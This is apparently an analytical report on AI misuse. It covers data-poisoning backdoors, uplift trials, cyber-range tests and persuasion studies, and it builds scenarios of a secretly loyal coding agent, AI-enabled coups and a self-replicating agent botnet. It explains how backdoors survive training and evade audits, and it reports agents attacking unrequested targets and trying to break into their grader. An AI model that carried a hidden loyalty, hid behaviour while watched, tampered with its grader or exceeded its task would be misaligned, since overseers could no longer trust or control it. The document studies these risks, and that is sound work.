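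### Backdoors from poisoned training data

Clearing an assistant's memory does not remove a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour is in the model. An attacker can create a backdoor by planting documents where a developer will collect them as training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models hard to poison.

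*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers, who included staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

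They measured success by how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a score of how unpredictable it is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research, they would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the extra clean text. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, because today's leading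 models are far larger than the largest one tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly, which gives their claim some support.

Few attackers would want gibberish for its own sake. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. A state that wanted a coding model to write insecure software only for a foreign government would need a much more specific behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether that would take more documents.

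In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, additional training in which it learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This backdoor gives an attacker more flexible control than one that only produces gibberish, because anyone who knows the trigger can make a different request each time. But the attacker has to get access to the data for this later stage of training, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, and there has been less research on how practical that is.

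A backdoor also has to survive any later training. To test this, Souly and colleagues used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test the backdoor against the safety training that developers normally carry out before release, and they state that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

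*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training, and it found that they could. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Hubinger's team added the backdoors after the initial training, however, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor from documents planted on the web would persist. Another 2024 study, by Zhang and colleagues, inserted backdoors during initial training that made models produce gibberish, and found that they survived two common kinds of later training. Its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Souly and colleagues consider the findings so far inconclusive.

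Pliny the Liberator's attack on DeepSeek R1 came closer to being complete because it worked on a model that people were using. Pliny published what he had done, so the attack doesn't show that a state could keep a backdoor secret for years.

Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger is difficult. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Llama, the poisoned models refused harmful requests as usual when the trigger was absent, even if a similar phrase took its place. They also performed about as well as clean models on standard tests. A developer could search the training data, but Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) taught a model to give chosen responses that never appeared there, so a search for those responses would find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne consider methods for auditing data and models significantly underdeveloped.

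Defenders do have the advantage of acting after the attacker, which Souly and colleagues give as a reason for publishing their results. Once the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents, the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker may not have anticipated. Developers also replace their models often, and a backdoor disappears with the old model unless the poisoned documents get into the next one's training data.

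## Experiments on whether AI makes mass harm easier

The worst outcomes in arguments about AI misuse include an engineered epidemic, the shutdown of essential services and the manipulation of a whole electorate. Researchers can't run experiments on any of these, so they test smaller, safer tasks that require some of the same abilities and measure how much AI helps, which is called uplift.

In the clearest design, researchers choose a stand-in task and assign people at random to do it with or without an AI system. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined. The comparison group should keep ordinary internet access, since an attacker without AI would have that too. The researchers can then divide one group's success rate by the other's:

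risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. The ratio alone doesn't show how many more people would succeed. It is 2 whether AI raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from 40% to 80%, but the second change should worry a government far more.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

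Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no technical instruction.

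All participants could use the internet. The 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

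The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was likely even if AI helped a fair amount.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

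Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, against 55.3% of the others. The AI group also did this about six days sooner. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

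### What the null result rules out

The trial is strong evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models would let a large share of novices do this work. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the other group. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

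It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect, and someone arguing from worst cases can reply that an epidemic needs only one success. That reply has some force, but how much depends on how many people are trying. If ten people in the world tried something at which one novice in 1,000 succeeds, a 1.4-fold uplift would raise the chance of at least one success from about 1% to 1.4%. With 10,000 people trying, there would probably be several successes even without AI. The number of people who want to cause an epidemic therefore matters at least as much as the uplift, and a laboratory trial can't measure that number.

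The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But working only in four-hour sessions, without help from other people, made it harder, while an attacker might have years. The researchers paid the participants by the hour, so the trial couldn't show whether AI would lead more people to start such a project or keep them from giving up.

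Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on some of this work, and people are getting better at using them. Practice may not help much, though, since participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

### Experts with newer models

Developers' own assessments from 2026 are more worrying, but they mostly concern a different group: people who already have resources or expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, gave limited uplift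 to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. It was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

These statements are all compatible with a null result for novices. An expert can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and use a good one, whereas a novice may fail in the lab even with perfect instructions. Uplift for novices would increase the number of people capable of an attack, which is the concern behind claims that AI could let almost anyone make a weapon. If AI instead helped well-resourced groups, the number of possible attackers would stay small but each would become more dangerous. Those groups include states, which others can usually threaten with retaliation.

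The evidence is also of a different kind, because Hong and colleagues published a comparison that outsiders can check, while Anthropic gave a judgement about its own product. "Significantly" isn't a number, so it can't be compared with an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's incentives don't clearly favour one answer, because admitting to a danger invites restrictions but also advertises the model's power. Its statement is a good reason to run a trial with experts and current models, but it is much weaker evidence than such a trial would provide.

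### Simulated attacks on company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. These tests measure what a model can do by itself, which matters most for an attacker who has few skills and leaves the work to the model. They are not uplift trials, because no comparison group of people attempts the same attack without AI.

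One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts.

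| Month (2026) | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
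| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower comes closest to mass harm because it involves *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of its network, so the test didn't show what the model could do with the equipment.

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. AISI's results are consistent with that, but they make the hacking ability harder to dismiss, because AISI is a government body with nothing to sell and it found the ability in models from two companies.

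The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. A success rate of three in ten is more useful to an attacker under these conditions than on a defended network, because the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But if there is a 50% chance after each failure that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 46%.

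AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security controls, including automatic protection on its machines, and no planted route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and explains that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had described it as nearly completing The Last Ones.

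Zero Energy still had nobody watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company, including that the range had no real users or cloud services and that AISI had to turn off an important protection for passwords for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models skip part of the attack by reaching internal systems without breaking in first, although they had no login details.

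Some of these differences make a real network harder to attack, but others make it easier. Many companies, unlike Zero Energy, have old, badly maintained machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

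This is the strongest experimental evidence of a new ability in any of the three fields, but breaking into a company is an intermediate goal. Most of the hackers in the documented cases wanted money or secrets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On that view, the first result of better hacking models would be more extortion and spying. Cutting off a country's electricity would also require an attacker who wanted to do it, and equipment that operators couldn't quickly restart.

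### Winning an argument and swaying a country

The persuasion experiments do compare AI with human persuaders, but they don't measure how much AI helps a human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, some of whom took part several times. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

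The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them and tried again, they still lost.

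AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the trained debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. A propagandist would therefore not need to check the claims.

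In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

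Swaying a country would require reaching people who haven't agreed to listen. The participants in the political conversations were paid, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic caught had trouble getting any genuine engagement. If a campaign in a country of 40 million voters managed to hold such conversations with 5% of them, or two million people, and the conversations worked as well as those in the study, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.6 points out of 100 at first and about 0.1 points some months later. The other side could also use AI.

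There are two good replies to this. An attacker could run the campaign in the last days before a close vote, when the effect wouldn't have time to fade and a shift of half a point might matter. Someone who secretly controlled a chatbot that people already use would also have much less trouble reaching them, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These experiments haven't tested either possibility, and a changed rating on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean a changed vote.

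The study is more directly relevant to fraud. A scammer needs only one payment, so it doesn't matter if the victim has second thoughts a month later. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than emptying a savings account.

### From one step to a whole attack

Each of these experiments tests one part of what an attack requires. Suppose a biological attack requires a group to obtain materials, make the agent and release it effectively, and the group has a 10% chance of succeeding at each stage it reaches. Its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If AI makes success at the second stage 1.4 times as likely and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 1.4 in 1,000. Even if AI made success at that stage certain, the overall chance would rise only to 1 in 100.

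The same arithmetic limits what a reassuring result can show. A model that is useless at the second stage might be very good at the first, such as finding a supplier who asks no questions, and a trial that hands out the materials would not test for this. If the group had almost no chance at the second stage without AI, even a small improvement there could multiply the overall chance many times. To estimate the uplift for a whole attack, researchers would need to know which stage is hardest for a particular attacker, which differs between a lone student and a state laboratory.

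Careful trials with people also take so long to plan, run and publish that their results will nearly always describe models that attackers have already stopped using. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the trial ended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is less time than a careful trial takes, and the next two leading models beat that trend.

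Tests of the leading closed models also indicate what open-weight models may soon be able to do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh therefore expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. AISI tested Astra without safeguards, and anyone will be able to run those open-weight models the same way.

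## Constructed scenarios: hidden loyalties, sabotage and seizure of power

Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government or bring down a country's banks, and researchers couldn't test such outcomes by experiment, so people who worry about them write scenarios. They pick an ending and work backward, step by step, through what would have to happen first, until they reach something plausible today. This breaks a vague fear into separate conditions that readers can check against existing cases, counts and experiments, though a scenario isn't evidence that any of its steps will happen.

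### A coding agent that works for a foreign state

Banerjee and Aarne set their story in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent years and billions of dollars breaking into systems one at a time, and defenders often fix the flaws before it can use them. Because a handful of coding agents now write most American software, corrupting one of them would give China access to many systems at once. Chinese officers steal the login details of several engineers at an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned material that will get past the filters.

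The finished model writes sound code for most people. When it detects an American project, it occasionally adds a subtle bug, but too rarely for its work to look worse than other AI-written code. Millions of engineers adopt it, including some at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. China uses the bugs to attack American infrastructure and gains full access to payment systems, military systems and industrial controls. The AI company finds out nine months later. Nobody can tell the poisoned code from the rest, so companies and government agencies effectively rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch, and Chinese software companies gain customers abroad.

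The motive for sabotage is the easiest part of the scenario to support. Banerjee and Aarne point to Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. They also note that a state caught carrying out sabotage faces diplomatic consequences and perhaps retaliation. That should discourage attacks on infrastructure more than spying, because victims notice a power cut. A state with access to its rival's military systems might well prefer to keep spying and save the attack for a war.

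The shift to AI-written code had also begun when Banerjee and Aarne wrote. Large technology companies were reporting that AI produced 25% to 30% of their new code, and the creator of Claude Code had said that AI wrote everything he contributed in December 2025. But the scenario also depends on a single agent writing nearly all new code. If five agents shared the work equally, a poisoned one would write about 19% of it. That would still be a disaster, but companies could use the other four to check the suspect code.

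Experiments partly support the poisoning step. Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, though they didn't test anything as specific as insecure code for one country. Banerjee and Aarne themselves call poisoning public data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect. This is why the officers in the story break into the company first. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. However, that experiment concerned a later stage of training, where most of the data comes from private sources.

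Deciding when the model should misbehave is a harder problem. An American AI company would probably test its coding agent on American projects, so its testers might notice a model that planted bugs in all of them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a narrower trigger, such as a secret phrase that Chinese agents inside the target organisations would add to the code. They assume that China has such agents in tens to hundreds of Western companies and government agencies, which is enough for a very serious spying operation but not for one that reaches the whole economy. They also suggest that the model could react to the names of particular organisations, which would require no insiders. The attackers would then have to choose their targets before training, and each added name would make a tester more likely to come across one.

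The weakest step is the failure to recover. Software companies normally keep a record of every change to their code, so they would know which parts dated from those nine months and could have other models search them for bugs. A defender of the story could fairly reply that a search finds only some of the bugs, and that intruders who have already used them may have left themselves other ways in. But this supports a long and expensive clean-up more than a rewrite of everything.

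### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne use the word "sabotage" more narrowly than usual. *Model sabotage* means making a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. *Model subversion* means giving a model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. The coding agent is a case of subversion, even though the story ends with damage that most people would call sabotage.

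Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that attackers are unlikely to invest much in model sabotage at current levels of capability, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and weapons development doesn't yet depend on AI. They think both conditions could soon change. Their concession covers only model sabotage, so a critic can't fairly use it against the coding-agent story. Model sabotage is also fairly easy to detect, since a developer that regularly measures its model's performance would see the drop.

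Subversion ranges from crude to sophisticated. A crude example is a model with a systematic political bias, such as a preference for the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can find the bias by asking the model many political questions, but removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that refuses to engage any target with a certain visual marker. They think simple backdoors are already feasible.

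A secretly loyal model would give an attacker the wide reach of a biased model and the concealment of a backdoored one. A biased model is detectable because it is biased everywhere, and a backdoored model stays hidden by behaving normally most of the time. A secretly loyal model could serve the attacker in many situations the attacker hadn't foreseen and still pass its tests, because it would work out for itself when to act and when it was being watched.

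Banerjee and Aarne think a backdoor differs from a secret loyalty mainly in how capable the model is. On this view, the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might give a future one a loyalty that it schemes to advance. But they say it is unclear whether poisoning public data could do this, since a loyalty may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows. An attacker with access to the developer's training data would have a better chance. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which models hid their intentions from their developers. These experiments support the claim that a model could conceal a loyalty, but they don't show that an attacker could choose whom the model is loyal to.

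A model that is good enough at deception to fool its developer's tests could fool the attacker's tests too, so a government that planted a loyalty couldn't be sure that it had worked. Attackers might accept that uncertainty if failure would do them little harm, but someone who planned to rely on the model in a coup could face prison or death if the loyalty failed.

### Seizing power with fewer people

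A senior executive at an AI company may not have to break in to plant a secret loyalty, as an outsider would. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, give business reasons for unusual access and influence internal reviews. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage a coup without AI.

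Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officers have to pass on orders, and officials have to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems did these jobs, a small group could seize power with far less help.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of 1,000 people would stay secret only about 0.004% of the time (0.99 to the power of 1,000), and a plot of 50 people about 61% of the time. Real plotters don't behave independently, and some coups succeed because each soldier sees the others going along. But the calculation shows why AI wouldn't have to replace everyone to make a coup much easier.

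Davidson describes three routes to power, according to the summary of another interview, Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). One is a military coup, in which the plotters subvert a country's existing armed forces. This requires that the military has already handed much of its work to AI systems, that a few people can control those systems, either openly or through a secret loyalty, and that no other part of the military can stop them in time. Banerjee and Aarne report that the value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. However, those contracts covered work such as logistics and intelligence analysis, and an army that uses AI for such work still needs soldiers.

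A private group could also build its own AI-controlled army, which Davidson calls self-built hard power. This is the hardest route to support with current evidence. The group would need factories, weapons and somewhere to put them, and it would have to keep the government from noticing or acting until the force was strong enough to win. The freelancers in Russia who designed software for a drone swarm got as far as a simulation and some circuit boards.

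In the remaining route, *autocratisation*, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their own power. This route needs the least new technology, because the leader already controls the police and the army. It is also the best supported by documented cases. In the Malian and Chinese surveillance operations, AI replaced staff who might have objected to the work, but not the officers who make the arrests.

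AI systems can refuse orders too, but their refusals protect much better against a developer's customers than against its executives. In the influence operation in the Central African Republic, for example, Claude refused to name real people as militants. But AISI's testers worked with versions of GPT-6 Astra whose safeguards against hacking had been disabled, so versions that refuse less do exist inside the companies, and a plotter with the right job could use one.

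Critics can object that a government can prevent such a coup by keeping people in command and requiring several of them to approve any use of force. This objection is strong against a coup by someone who openly controls the AI systems, but weaker against a secret loyalty, because the people approving an order would trust a system that was working for someone else. The danger would also increase if AI systems did most of an AI company's research, since fewer employees would know what went into its models. But this reply to the objection makes the coup depend on secret loyalties, which Banerjee and Aarne say current models cannot have. The plotters would also no longer have the people who could have checked whether the AI was loyal to them.

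### A botnet that takes over the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and used the claim to argue that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

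The scenario has no human attacker. Amodei starts from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He reasons that a much more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could cause a catastrophe. He thinks agents may become that capable soon, because AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI.

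For this to happen, a swarm would have to escape control, break into a huge number of different devices, find enough computing power to keep running, and resist attempts to remove it. The escape has a precedent, though Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters turned off. It's less clear why agents that were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored would go on to seize the internet. One answer is that computing power and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any purpose, so agents might pursue them as intermediate goals, though the intrusion doesn't show that these agents would have gone on to seize the internet.

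Most of the security specialists Sabin interviewed agreed that swarms of agents are dangerous, but not that one could take over everything. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many separate networks that use different technology. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described AI agents' need for computing power as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once someone has hijacked the devices, but every AI agent needs a model to run on. A company can cut off an agent that uses its model, and an open-weight model needs computers that somebody has to provide.

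Anthropic tried to answer this objection in October with experiments on whether an AI model could spread by running on hijacked household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a small model set up the software for running AI on eight of nine types of hardware. In another test, 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each ran a medium-sized model together. They produced 0.39 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per second, so 500 tokens, less than a page of text, would take about 21 minutes.

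The researchers also tested whether a model could spread across eight simulated devices that they had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it ran on a separate computer because the devices were too small for it, and it installed a different, much smaller model on them. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. So no model in the test was both small enough to run on the devices and able to spread reliably.

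Anthropic expects that gap to close. It projected that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more skeptical. He said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make" and that he saw some "vendor exaggeration".

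Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, thinks self-replicating models are coming but will mostly take over work that people do now. In 2016, the Mirai botnet ran on many kinds of device, including ordinary cameras and routers, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. AI might automate that job, though Bailey told Engadget that Anthropic had not demonstrated this convincingly. He also expects that an AI botnet would install a small program on each device and direct it from elsewhere, rather than copy the whole model to each one. That would make the botnet more practical, but defenders could still target the larger machines that run the model.

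Past botnets give some idea of the scale. Kimwolf, one of the largest, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Those hijacked televisions and phones were a tiny fraction of the billions of devices on the internet, but a botnet can do damage far beyond the devices it controls. According to Engadget, when criminals used the Mirai botnet against Sony's PlayStation network, they also hit a company that helps browsers find websites, which made Amazon, PayPal and Twitter unreachable for many people in the United States and Europe. Sony estimated its own loss at about $2.7 million. Total losses across the affected companies must have been higher, but still far below Amodei's figure.

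The more modest version of his claim is much easier to defend. In SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, Diana Kelley of Noma Security called taking over the entire internet "a huge leap", but thought that poorly controlled agents could soon run large botnets and cause substantial damage. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. A criminal could also start an AI botnet on purpose, without a swarm going rogue. Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open-weight models when Claude's safeguards got in their way, and Canal says the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove.

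Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence, but the specialists' objections about computing power would be just as strong if Amodei had nothing to gain.

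Amodei's claim is also hard to test because he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover. If September 2027 passed without one, that wouldn't prove him wrong. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Global News that it makes more sense to treat Anthropic's October post as a hypothetical than as a prediction. It makes more sense to treat the original claim that way too, even though it came with a date.

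### A small group that wants mass casualties

The most frightening scenarios involve a few people using AI to kill thousands or more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei believes there could be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, meaning AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, which could produce biological agents or weapons systems. A group planning such an attack would have to want mass death, acquire what it needs, make a working weapon and deliver it to a large number of people. The idea of a genius in every laptop makes these steps sound like a single act.

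AI companies' records contain less evidence about whether a group wants to carry out an attack than about any other stage. Anthropic's biological cases didn't show that anyone intended harm. The group would also have to stay committed through months of preparation, setbacks and second thoughts. AI has no obvious effect on how many people want to kill strangers, but it might increase how many of them can try, because someone who would have had to recruit a chemist, a biologist and an engineer could ask an AI system instead. Any of those recruits might have gone to the police, so AI could remove an unplanned protection here, as it could in a coup.

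The group has to get its materials and equipment from outside suppliers. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* defines powerful AI partly by its ability to do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Such a system could handle the correspondence, but suppliers can still ask questions, refuse to sell or report a suspicious customer.

Researchers have studied making the weapon more than any other stage, and the evidence so far gives more reason to worry about well-resourced groups than about novices. An AI system can direct an experiment, but until robots can do laboratory work cheaply and reliably, a person has to carry it out, and that person may be clumsy or impatient.

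A group that has made something harmful may still fail to deliver it to more than a few people. There is little public evidence about how much AI helps with delivery, because no responsible researcher could run a realistic test. Hospitals and public health agencies can also limit the harm afterwards. A scenario that goes straight from production to a final death toll leaves all of this out.

Critics can rightly argue that the whole attack is very unlikely because all four stages have to go well, but treating the stages as independent can understate its chances. A group that is competent enough to acquire materials unnoticed is probably also better than average at the other stages. Suppose that one in ten groups that want mass casualties is competent and has an 80% chance at each of the other three stages, and that the rest have a 1% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is then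 8.9%, and cubing that figure gives an overall chance of about 0.07%. The correct answer is about 5.1% (0.1 × 0.8³, plus a negligible amount for the incompetent groups), more than 70 times higher.

The numbers are invented, but anyone who estimates the stages one at a time could make the same mistake. An AI system that made incompetent groups slightly better at one stage would barely change the total, but one that made them competent, by planning the work, catching mistakes and keeping them to a schedule, would raise their chances at every stage. An uplift trial that covers a single stage would not detect most of that effect.

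### What scenarios reveal and how they mislead

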